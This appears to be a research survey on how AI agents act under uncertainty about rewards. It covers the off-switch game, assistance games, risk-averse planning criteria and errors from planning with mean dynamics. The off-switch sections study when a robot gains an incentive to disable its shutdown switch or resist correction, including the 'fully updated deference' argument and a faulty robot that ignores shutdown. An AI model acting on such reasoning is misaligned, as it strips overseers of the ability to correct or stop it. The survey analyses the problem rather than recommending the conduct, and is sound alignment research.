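If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting yields

½ · [ 10(1 − e) − 8e ] = 5 − 9e

This is more than 1 only when e is below 4/9. At e = ½ her decision is random, and waiting yields 0.5, half of what the robot would get by acting. The robot is as uncertain about U as before, but it can no longer learn anything from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch pressed at random to a lightning strike. A robot that is certain that U = 1 expects 1 − e from waiting, so any chance of a mistake gives it a reason to disable the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly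 concludes that when people are boundedly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

For a Gaussian belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting has an exact formula. Let g(U) be the probability that she lets an action of value U go ahead, and g′(U) the slope of that curve. Then

gain = σ² · E[ g′(U) ] − |μ| · P(she overrules the robot)

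Here "overrules" means that she reverses the choice the robot would have made without her. The second term is the expected loss if she did this at random. The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when her decision depends more strongly on U. With μ = 1, σ = 9 and a rational person, the terms are 3.57 and 0.46, so the gain is 3.11. If σ is small and her decisions are erratic, the gain is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler should not be able to switch the car off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any kind of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

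A designer might try to make a robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy estimate of a customer's utility and treats it as noisier than it is. The robot had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value for the customer. Value was highest when the robot's variance matched that of the correct posterior, and excess uncertainty reduced value more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

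### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps both players rational and gives them the same payoff. In one example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, while her assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

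| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 1.75. The best policy for her therefore has the assistant bypass her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational.

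Giving her more information doesn't always make the assistant defer to her more. Garber and colleagues construct a variant with a third version, 1.1. The assistant should always wait for her decision when she can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, it should wait for her decision on one type of code and run the other at once, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3 but means she makes fewer of the decisions.

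They also prove that if the assistant can report all its observations, it can always defer without loss. If the person can report all of hers, the assistant never needs to defer. These results assume that asking doesn't reduce the reward. In the example with +10 and −8, the robot should stop asking a perfectly rational person if each question reduces the reward by more than 4.

### Why people teach

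The off-switch game is an assistance game, in which a person and a robot act in a shared environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced these games under the name in its title and used the office supplies as its example. The robot's later actions also affect the person's reward, so she should consider what the robot will infer from her actions.

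Suppose a paperclip is worth θ = 0.48 to her and a staple is worth 0.52. Two staples are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth 1, so if she were working alone she would make two staples. But a robot that expects her to choose as if she were alone would conclude only that θ is below ½. It would put the mean of θ at ¼ and make 90 staples, which are worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that the two items are about equally valuable and makes the mixed batch, which is worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 from the robot's.

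The robot can then take her teaching into account. If it responds to two staples by making 90 staples, to two paperclips by making 90 paperclips, and to one of each by making the mixed batch, she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that knows this will infer that θ is in that range when she makes one of each, rather than that θ is exactly ½.

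*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a robot that ignores teaching can be impossible to steer. Its example is a building task with two possible target shapes. Two blocks are in place, and the person and the robot will each add one. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block is worth +1 and each incorrect block −1.

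Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability b and assumes that she builds as though she were alone. If she wants the wide shape, she must place her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, either position is fine, so she would choose the side half the time. After she places a block at the side, the robot's probability for the wide shape is

b / ( b + ½(1 − b) ) = 2b / (1 + b)

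With b = 0.2 this is only 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she places hers on top, the robot is sure she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. Whenever b is below 1/3, she cannot get the wide shape, even if she never makes a mistake.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that expects her to teach. She imagines how a robot that ignores teaching would respond, allowing for some randomness in its choices. If she wants the tall shape, placing a block on top is better, because the imagined robot is then more likely to finish the shape correctly. A block at the side is therefore evidence that she wants the wide shape. After she places one there, the robot's probability for the wide shape approaches 100% as her choices approach perfect rationality, provided that probability started above zero. With b = 0.2 and moderate noise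 (an inverse temperature of 1 for the imagined robot and 5 for her), their formulas give 71%, well above the previous maximum of 33%.

They prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in games they call action-separable, where each goal has its own set of best teaching actions, no action belongs to two sets, and teaching doesn't reduce the reward. Computing the solution is then about as easy as planning with a known goal. The office example falls outside this class because the person loses 0.04 in reward by teaching, and three possible actions can't distinguish every value of θ.

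The proof also assumes that both players know the prior and that the person teaches. Suppose b = 0.2 but she builds as though she were alone. A robot that expects teaching will build the wrong shape half the time when she wants the tall one, for an average reward of 1.2. A robot that ignores teaching will always get the tall shape right and the wide shape wrong, for an average of 1.6. If she does teach, the robot that expects it gets 2. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the concern about wrong assumptions, but argue that expecting teaching gives people more control over the outcome even when the model of them is inaccurate. Here, she could get either shape from the robot that expects teaching once she had learned the convention, but not from the robot that ignores it.

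Two other papers try to make assistance games practical. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas the few earlier experiments had about ten or fewer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated version in which the person learns a policy for choosing actions based on her private information, and the assistant learns a policy for responding to those actions. Its algorithms are efficient and reach nearly optimal joint policies without a central planner.

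### The problem of fully updated deference

A robot that is good at learning from people may eventually have nothing left to learn from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference. Their argument has five premises.

1. The agent has a probability distribution over reward functions and a rule for updating it on what people do.
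2. It defers to people only because their decisions contain information about the reward that it lacks.
3. It can also get this information while staying switched on, by watching people and asking them questions.
4. Once further evidence is no longer worth its cost, the agent maximizes its posterior-mean reward, and nobody can change its mind by reaching for the switch.
5. An agent that foresees this has a reason to protect itself now, so that it can finish learning and then act.

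If the agent's final posterior-mean reward is far from what people want, they will want to switch the agent off and it will resist, as would an agent that was certain of the wrong reward function from the start.

This can happen in the off-switch game. Suppose the robot can disable the switch, study the person, and then judge whether U is positive, with a probability q of being wrong. This yields 5 − 9q, while waiting for her decision yields 5 − 9e. The robot should disable the switch if it would make fewer mistakes than she does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this possibility in their conclusion, noting that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game. Garber and colleagues' result about a person who can report everything she knows has the same implication.

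Scott Alexander's essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute through the example of a robot that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off switch, so the robot concludes that blue paperclips were wrong and finds the other two theories equally likely. If it guesses between them, it can expect half of the attainable value. If it lets itself be switched off, people will pursue their real goal themselves, so shutting down is better if they can achieve more than half. With a million equally likely theories left, they would need to achieve only more than a millionth. But if the robot can stay on and find out which theory is true, it can expect all of the attainable value, so being switched off is no longer its best option.

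### Does a correct prior solve the problem?

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, replied to this argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Alexander published. He argued, among other things, that staying on to observe people is itself an action, so the robot should announce it and wait for permission as it would for any other action, unless it is certain that observing is harmless. This is right as long as people know more than the robot about whether observing would do harm. If the robot expects to judge that better than they do, the comparison between q and e applies again.

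Russell's main reply is that a robot could become certain of a terrible reward function only if its designers had given the true one a prior probability of zero. If the prior and the likelihood are both correct, the robot's expected return equals what people will actually receive, averaged over the situations in which it might have the same evidence. So when such a robot refuses to be switched off, people do better on average than if it had complied, though it may still be wrong in a particular case.

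A wrong prior removes this guarantee. Suppose a robot is certain that an action is worth 8 when it is really worth −100, and the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. If she tries to stop the robot, it will conclude that she is mistaken. If it had given −100 a probability of 1%, her attempt would have raised that probability to 8.3% and lowered the action's mean value from 6.92 to −1, so the robot would have stopped. It would also have had a reason to leave the off switch working, since waiting for her decision would have been worth 7.03, compared with 6.92 for acting immediately.

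*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error can have the same effect even if the robot has the right prior over the unknown parameter. In its example, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky route is worth 2 − 52θ, and a safe one is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error and values the risky route at 2 + 52θ. A faulty robot prefers the risky route whatever θ is, so it ignores both advice and shutdown instructions. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ = 1, so it loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, nothing the person does can make the average positive.

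If designers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, she can order the safe route and switch off any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But this fails if a faulty robot can find a path that avoids the places where she can switch it off. Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant to work when the designers' other precautions have failed, so it shouldn't depend on an error-free prior and reward function.

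Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about how bad the errors are likely to be. Russell says that a robot whose prior omits the true reward function, but includes one that secures 99.9% of the attainable value, would probably still do far better for people than they could do unaided. Yudkowsky expects that, under any rule people currently know how to state, the final posterior-mean reward would be so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about. He adds that a perfect rule would make the robot safe to leave running but still not willing to accept correction. Alexander sees the main question as whether a robot could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

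Fully updated deference is therefore a weak objection to learning rewards from people under a good prior, because the robot's eventual refusal to defer then does no harm on average. The difficulty is finding such a prior and computing with it. The objection is much stronger against relying on uncertainty to protect against mistakes in the prior, because the robot evaluates every correction using that same prior. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, raises two related doubts about the off-switch game. An agent may not value learning, and even if it does, it may not be certain that it will learn people's actual preferences.

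### Deference without uncertainty

An agent could also comply with a shutdown request for reasons unrelated to what it learns from the request. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes his dog, which would rather eat something unpleasant it has picked up but drops it when asked. He uses the example to distinguish an agent's unconditional preferences from its preferences given a request. In the off-switch game, a request affects the robot's choice by changing its beliefs, so it has no effect once the robot has nothing left to learn, whereas an agent that valued compliance itself would still comply.

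*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) takes this approach. It argues that the off-switch result applies only to an agent already trying to maximize a person's utility, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. It gives a way to modify any goal so that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise pursues its original goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts Garber and colleagues' game and shows that a small set of utilities is enough to guarantee corrigibility there. It counts the off switch as working only if the assistant would turn off after waiting for the person and being told to shut down.

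Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem tend to reduce performance considerably, and that the case for accepting this loss rests on assumptions that need more support. He also examines an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, which he considers the most comprehensive test so far of whether AI models resist shutdown. He points out that continuing the task in that experiment would cause no significant harm.

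## How does aversion to risk bring the spread back in?

If the robot in the off-switch game has nobody to ask and maximizes expected return, it takes the action worth either +10 or −8, because the action's mean value is 1. A designer might prefer the robot to do nothing rather than risk losing 8. A robot built to follow this preference is risk-averse and no longer acts as though it were certain of R̄.

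Suppose the office robot takes the square root of each option's return before averaging over θ. Under belief A, 90 paperclips score √54 = 7.35 and the mixed batch scores √50 = 7.07, so the robot still makes the 90 paperclips. Under belief B, the paperclips score (√18 + √90)/2 = 6.86 and the mixed batch still scores 7.07, so the robot makes 50 of each.

The proof of the theorem moves the average over reward functions inside J(π; R), which works because J is linear in R. The square root of J is concave (it curves downwards) rather than linear, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average. The gap is 0.48 for 90 paperclips under belief B and zero for the mixed batch, which brings the same return under both hypotheses.

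### Criteria that penalize spread

Another option is to maximize the posterior mean of J(π; R) minus a multiple of its posterior variance. Under belief B, the variance is 1,296 for the paperclips and 0 for the mixed batch, so the robot switches to the mixed batch once the multiplier exceeds 4/1,296, or about 0.003. This rule can make bad choices because it penalizes values above the mean as well as below it. An action worth +1 or +19 with equal probability has a mean of 10 and a variance of 81. With a multiplier of 0.2, it scores −6.2, so the robot would rather do nothing, even though the action is better than nothing under both hypotheses.

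Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction f of the posterior. It avoids this mistake because a policy that does better than another under every reward function also has a higher CVaR. Over the worst half of belief B, 90 paperclips are worth 18, 90 staples are worth 0 and the mixed batch is worth 50. For larger f, the paperclips are worth 90 − 36/f, so the robot goes back to making them when f is above 90%. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary mean.

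The strictest criterion is the worst case, which is the lowest return under any reward function that the posterior does not rule out. The table compares belief B with a belief that gives θ = 0.2 a probability of only 1%. It omits staples because they score lower than paperclips in every row.

| Criterion | 90 paperclips, θ = 0.2 at 50% | 90 paperclips, θ = 0.2 at 1% | 50 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
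| Mean | 54 | 89.3 | 50 |
| Mean of the square root | 6.86 | 9.43 | 7.07 |
| Mean minus 0.01 × variance | 41.0 | 88.8 | 50 |
| CVaR over the worst half | 18 | 88.6 | 50 |
| Worst case | 18 | 18 | 50 |

In the 1% column, only the worst-case robot still makes the mixed batch. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) criticize worst-case bounds because such bounds can depend on a reward function that is extremely unlikely given the demonstrations.

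A designer can also combine the mean with the CVaR. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) maximize λ times the mean plus (1 − λ) times the CVaR, where λ reflects how much risk the user accepts. With belief B and the CVaR taken over the worst half, the robot makes paperclips only if λ is above 8/9. Brown, Niekum and Petrik argue for giving the mean some weight even in dangerous settings, because a car that considers only improbable disasters might never merge onto a busy highway.

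Avoiding low returns can increase regret. The earlier action worth +10 or −8 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9, so a robot that subtracts more than one ninth of the standard deviation from the mean does nothing. Its regret is then 10 or 0, whereas acting would have given 0 or 8. Inaction therefore raises both the average regret and the largest possible regret. Petrik and colleagues argue against penalizing uncertainty when the aim is to limit regret, because an uncertain action may also have a large upside.

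### The penalty under a Gaussian posterior

Suppose the weights w have a Gaussian posterior with mean w̄ and covariance matrix Σ. The return w·μ(π) is a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean is w̄·μ(π), and its standard deviation is

s(π) = √( μ(π)ᵀ Σ μ(π) )

We can therefore write the return as w̄·μ(π) + s(π)Z, where Z is a standard normal variable. Adding a constant to a variable adds the same constant to its CVaR, and multiplying it by a positive number multiplies its CVaR by that number. This gives

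CVaR = w̄·μ(π) − k·s(π)

Here −k is the average of Z over its lowest fraction f. Integrating the normal density shows that k equals the density at the edge of that fraction, divided by f, so k is 0.80 for the worst half and 2.06 for the worst 5%. With the concave utility −exp(−aJ) and a Gaussian posterior, the penalty is (a/2)·s(π)² instead, so this utility ranks policies by their mean minus a/2 times their variance.

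The first term of the formula is the expected return under R̄. The second is a multiple of s, the standard deviation of w along the policy's feature expectations, so uncertainty in other directions has no effect. For example, suppose θ is Gaussian with the same mean (0.6) and standard deviation (0.4) as belief B. For p paperclips and q staples, s is 0.4 × |p − q|, which is 36 for either pure batch. It is 0 for the mixed batch, because any overestimate of a paperclip's value comes with an equal underestimate of a staple's, so the errors cancel. The robot makes the mixed batch once k exceeds 1/9.

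Penalizing each item separately would not capture this. Each item's value has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the penalties would add up to 40k for the mixed batch and 36k for 90 paperclips. The robot would then choose paperclips over the mixed batch for every k.

### Ignorance and chance

All these criteria penalize differences in J(π; R) between reward functions. But J(π; R) is an average over chance events, so the criteria ignore spread that comes from chance. Suppose a faulty machine makes either 180 paperclips or none, with equal probability. If the robot is certain that θ = 0.6, the expected return is 54, the same as for 90 paperclips from a reliable machine, so even a robot that judges each policy by its worst case over reward functions would be indifferent between the two machines.

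Brown and colleagues distinguish epistemic risk, which comes from ignorance, from aleatoric risk, which comes from chance. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) write in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that earlier work on risk in reinforcement learning mostly dealt with aleatoric risk under a known reward function.

The distinction can determine whether the robot should toss a coin. Suppose that, under belief B, the mixed batch contains only 40 of each item and is worth 40 for certain. The robot could instead toss a fair coin to choose between 90 paperclips and 90 staples. Its expected return is then (18 + 72)/2 = 45 if θ = 0.2 and (90 + 0)/2 = 45 if θ = 1.0. The CVaR over the worst half of the posterior is therefore 45, which is more than 40, so the robot should toss the coin. A robot as averse to the coin's randomness as to uncertainty about θ would choose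 the mixed batch, because the coin toss is equally likely to yield a batch worth 18, 72, 90 or 0, and the worst half of those outcomes averages 9.

Aversion to chance can also force an agent to remember what it has received. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that first gets 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives a mean total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives exactly 1 every time, which is better if the variance multiplier is above 2. To do this, the agent has to remember the first reward. An agent averse only to spread across reward functions doesn't need memory if it gets no evidence along the way. Its objective depends only on how often it visits each state and takes each action there, and for any policy, some memoryless policy, possibly a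 random one, produces the same frequencies.

### Lavaland

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses risk aversion to protect a robot from omissions in the reward function its designer wrote. The robot treats the written function as evidence about the true one. Let φ̃ be the average features the robot would collect by following the written function in the training environment. The designer writes that function with probability proportional to exp(β·w·φ̃), where w holds the true weights. The written function is therefore evidence only about situations that occur in training.

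The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid on which a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which the designer had not considered. In the simplest version, the robot could recognize each terrain directly. In a harder version, it received only 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The designer turned these into a reward function either with a linear regression on 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains or with a classifier that labelled each square as one of those terrains.

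Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots that inferred a posterior and planned cautiously entered lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that took the written function literally. Results with the regression were similar to the simplest version's. All the methods did worse with the classifier, partly because it could misclassify a lava square as the target.

The posterior alone would not have kept the robot out of the lava. Every possible lava weight predicts the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the written function provides no evidence about that weight. If the prior treats the weights as independent and is symmetric around zero for lava, the posterior mean for lava is also zero. Suppose the lava weight is −1 or +1 with equal probability, dirt is worth 0, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The direct route crosses three lava squares, and going round them takes two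 extra steps. Under R̄, the direct route earns 0.2 more, so a risk-neutral robot crosses the lava. Over the worst half of the posterior, the lava squares subtract 3 from the reward, so a risk-averse robot goes round. A risk-neutral robot would go round only if the mean lava weight were below about −0.07.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, planned with the posterior mean but acknowledged that it ignores uncertainty. They had people design a separate reward function for each training environment, then combined these into one posterior. On average, this took 51.4% less time than designing one function for all the environments and led to 69.8% less regret in new ones. Planning with the mean can evidently work well, but their studies compared ways of designing rewards, not ways of planning.

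The Lavaland planner drew samples of the weights from the posterior and maximized the worst-case reward across them. It could choose the worst sample once for the whole path or separately for each step. The stepwise method is more cautious because a different sample can apply at each step. In the office, it would give a paperclip a value of 0.2 and a staple a value of 0, so the original mixed batch would be worth 10 and 90 paperclips would be worth 18. These values leave out the benefit of hedging, as the separate penalties did. In Lavaland, though, the stepwise method was substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this was because a single sample had to capture the worst case for only one terrain at a time.

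Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a different constant to each candidate reward function leaves the best policy for R̄ unchanged if the task has a fixed length, but it can change the worst case. In the example above, dirt is worth 0 and lava is uncertain. If the designer sets lava to 0 instead, dirt is worth +1 or −1, and a robot that plans for the worst case will treat dirt as the dangerous terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and setting the reward of the average features from training to zero worked best.

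They also point out that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. They add that the method needs a prior that includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines cautious planning with questions to people, so the robot can learn about new terrain and become less cautious as its posterior narrows.

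### Why backward planning fails

Ordinary planning works backwards with the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state to the best available sum of immediate reward and average discounted value of the next state. This requires the best plan from the start to remain best later on, which it may not with CVaR over the posterior. In the coin example, the best plan was worth 45. But once the coin has landed on paperclips, their CVaR is only 18, and the robot would rather make 40 of each, even though it has learned nothing about θ. A robot that plans backwards therefore values both results of the toss at 40 and never finds the plan worth 45.

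CVaR is a coherent risk measure, and every such measure equals the average under the most unfavourable reweighting of the posterior from some permitted set. For CVaR over the worst half, a reweighting can at most double each probability. After the coin lands on paperclips, the most unfavourable reweighting puts all the probability on θ = 0.2, and after staples, all on θ = 1.0. Before the toss, a single reweighting has to apply to both results, and no permitted reweighting brings the average below 45.

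In *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025) apply coherent risk measures to a posterior over transition probabilities and a general loss. They note that the combined objective usually has no Bellman equation, so they improve the policy by following the gradient of the whole objective. They tested this on Frozen Lake, a small grid world, with 50 independent data sets of each size. The table gives the average loss for their method at two levels of risk aversion and for a method that plans with the most likely transition probabilities. The best possible loss was 32.50.

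| Method | 5 observations | 50 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the posterior | 33.89 | 32.78 |
| CVaR over the worst 10% | 32.85 | 32.74 |
| Most likely transition probabilities | 37.06 | 33.34 |

The risk-averse policy could have a lower average loss than the risk-neutral one because there was only one true environment, as in Choi and Kim's example. The difference nearly disappeared as more data narrowed the posterior.

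Brown and colleagues show that when the reward is uncertain but the environment is finite and known, maximizing CVaR is a linear program, because J(π; R) is linear in the policy's visit frequencies. A computer can therefore solve it efficiently. Javed and colleagues extend the approach to neural network policies. At each update, they estimate the policy's expected return under every candidate reward, then improve the policy for the candidates in the worst tail as well as for the average. They use the same set of runs for all the estimates, so extra candidates take more computation but no extra interaction with the environment.

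A designer can keep the Bellman equation by applying the risk measure at every step, as *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for uncertain transition probabilities. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) also uses a stepwise equation. In the coin example, a stepwise CVaR gives a value of 40. The robot's later choices then agree with its plan, but it gives up the extra 5 from hedging.

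### Does the reward already include an attitude to risk?

The main objection to penalizing spread is that it may count risk aversion twice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms, she ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, about how preferences carry over time, under which this utility is a discounted sum of rewards. Such a reward function already includes the person's attitude to risk. If she assigns utilities of 18 and 90 to two batches, an even chance of either is by definition as good to her as a guaranteed batch worth 54. A robot that maximizes the expected square root of her utility would value that gamble at 47, so it would choose a guaranteed 50 instead and lose 4 of her expected utility.

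The spread in the robot's belief comes from ignorance rather than chance, but Boutilier's justification for averaging utilities treats ignorance and chance as stages of one gamble. One of the four axioms, independence, then implies that anyone who prefers C to both A and B must also prefer C to a coin toss between A and B. The CVaR robot violates this because it prefers 40 paperclips and 40 staples to 90 paperclips and to 90 staples, but prefers a coin toss between the last two to 40 of each.

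The usual data for learning rewards, however, don't establish a utility of this kind. Comparisons between outcomes that are certain involve no choices among gambles, and under the Bradley–Terry model the size of a reward difference reflects how consistently people choose. The experimenters picked the Lavaland rewards of +1, +0.1 and −0.2. Brown and Niekum fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to one, a convention that doesn't measure what is at stake.

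A reward that is linear in features also makes the ninetieth paperclip as valuable as the first. If a person's utility for a batch is the square root of the learned reward, taking the square root before averaging corrects the reward without counting anything twice. The theorem then applies to the corrected rewards. Their means under belief B are 6.86, 4.24 and 7.07, so the robot is right to make the mixed batch.

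This reply justifies correcting the reward when there is evidence about how people value gambles, but it doesn't justify any particular penalty. The learned reward and its square root rank guaranteed outcomes identically, so the designer would have to ask about a gamble to choose between them. For example, someone who values only paperclips could say whether she would rather have 50 for certain or an even chance of 18 or 90. If she prefers the gamble, the square root makes the robot too cautious for her.

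## What else breaks the equivalence?

A risk-neutral agent that gets no evidence while it acts can still go wrong by replacing an unknown quantity with its mean. The theorem holds because expected return is linear in the reward function. But expected return can be nonlinear in other unknowns, such as the probability that an action succeeds, and some common objectives are not linear in the reward.

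### Uncertain dynamics

Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step while it runs, and keeps running from one step to the next with an unknown probability p. Its expected return is

1 + γp + γ²p² + … = 1/(1 − γp)

With γ = 0.9, the machine is worth 10 if p = 1 and 1 if p = 0. If the two cases are equally likely, it is worth 5.5 on average. The mean of p is 0.5, but a machine known to have p = 0.5 is worth only 1.82. An agent that planned with the mean would therefore sell the machine for 3 and lose 2.5 on average. If the machine cost 1 per step instead of earning 1, the agent would refuse to pay 3 to get rid of it, even though keeping it would cost 5.5 on average.

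The mean gives the right probability for the next step but not for later ones. A machine that survives its first step must have p = 1, so the probability that it is still running after k steps is ½ for every k ≥ 1. Planning with the mean gives (½)ᵏ, as if each step were an independent coin toss. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) contrasts planning under a belief that changes after each transition with planning under a frozen belief, which uses the mean transition probabilities throughout.

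Fixing the transition probabilities at their posterior means is exact if no trajectory repeats a state-action pair whose transition probabilities are uncertain, and the posterior treats the transition probabilities of different state-action pairs as independent. The probability of a trajectory is then a product of independent factors, so its posterior mean is the product of the factors' means.

If the reward is also uncertain but independent of the dynamics, the agent can still use R̄. However, it has to average the feature expectations μ(π) over the possible dynamics instead of calculating them from the average dynamics. In the machine example, the only feature is whether the machine is running. Its discounted running time is 5.5 steps when averaged over the possible values of p, but 1.82 steps when calculated from the average p.

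### How large is the error?

The matrix formula from Ramachandran and Amir's proof, **V** = (I − γT)⁻¹**R**, is linear in the rewards **R** but not in the transition matrix T. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, expanded this formula to measure the effect of errors in T. Let T̄ and **R̄** be the posterior means, ΔT and Δ**R** the deviations from them, and X = (I − γT̄)⁻¹. Then

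E[**V**] = X**R̄** + γ²X·E[ΔT X ΔT]·X**R̄** + γX·E[ΔT X Δ**R**] + …

X**R̄** is the value an agent gets by planning with both means. The γ² term comes from uncertainty about the dynamics alone, and the last term shown comes from correlation between the dynamics and the rewards. The omitted terms contain products of three or more deviations.

For the machine, the γ² term is 0.81 × 0.25 × 1.82³ = 1.22. Adding it raises the estimate from 1.82 to 3.04, still well below 5.5, because a belief split between 0 and 1 is too wide for the approximation. If p were either 0.45 or 0.55, the estimate without the γ² term would be off by only 0.012, and adding the term would remove nearly all of that error.

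Mannor and colleagues measured the effect using records from a mail-order company deciding which customers to send catalogs. They sorted 1.72 million customers into 64 states by how recently and how often they had bought and how much they had spent. They then divided the data into 250 parts and estimated the value of the company's mailing policy from each. The estimates averaged $28.65, against $28.54 from the full data, a difference that was not statistically significant. The estimates had a standard deviation of $0.97, so the nonlinearity mattered much less than sampling error.

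The error grows as future rewards count for more. In a similar test with 100 parts, the average size of the bias rose from 0.14% of the policy's value at γ = 0.9 to 2.38% at γ = 0.996. These tests compare estimates from different data sets with one fixed truth, whereas a posterior describes uncertainty about the truth given one data set. Mannor and colleagues derive the Bayesian version in the paper's electronic companion and find almost the same formulas.

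Mannor and colleagues also warn against using the same estimates to choose a policy and to evaluate it. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent estimates each from 25 noisy observations with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages 0, but the higher of the two averages 0.11, so the chosen action looks better than it is. They suggest choosing the policy with one part of the data and evaluating it with another. A posterior mean from a correct prior and likelihood doesn't have this problem, because it is already the average true value given all the data.

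### When rewards and dynamics are correlated

Suppose the machine earns r per step, where r is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and p is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Planning with the means, r = 1 and p = 0.5, always gives 1.82, but the correct value depends on how r and p are related.

| Relation between r and p | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Independent | 5.5 |
| r = 2 exactly when p = 1 | 10 |
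| r = 2 exactly when p = 0 | 1 |

The differences of 4.5 in each direction are the covariance between the reward per step and the discounted running time. The same kind of error occurred in the office with the older machine, where the value of a paperclip was correlated with the number produced.

Learning from demonstrations can create such a correlation. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) infer both an expert's reward function and her beliefs about how the environment works. They point out that a high reward and over-optimistic beliefs can explain the same actions, so their prior includes a setting for how accurate the expert's beliefs are likely to be. This partly separates the two explanations.

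Suppose the expert's beliefs are accurate, and her choices leave two explanations equally likely. Either an action succeeds 90% of the time and gives a reward of 2 when it does, or it succeeds 30% of the time and gives a reward of 6. The expected reward is 1.8 under both. But the mean reward for success is 4 and the mean chance of success is 60%, so an agent that multiplied the two means would value the action at 2.4 and choose it over a guaranteed reward of 2.

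### Planning without a mean model

When the dynamics are known, averaging the rewards leaves the agent with a single ordinary planning problem. When the dynamics are uncertain, no such shortcut exists in general. *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle et al., 2021) reports that finding the policy with the highest weighted value across several candidate models is NP-hard, and that earlier exact methods had handled only small problems.

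The best policy may even have to be random. Suppose a robot faces a closed door with two levers. One lever opens the door, for a reward of 1, and the other does nothing, but the robot doesn't know which is which. Its policy can depend only on the state, so it can't remember which lever it has tried. If it always pulls the left lever, the door opens either at once or never, for an expected return of 0.5. If it tosses a coin at every step, the expected return is 0.5/(1 − 0.45) = 0.91, whichever lever works. Under the mean transition probabilities, each lever opens the door half the time at every step. Both policies then have an expected return of 0.91, so an agent that plans with the mean can't tell them apart.

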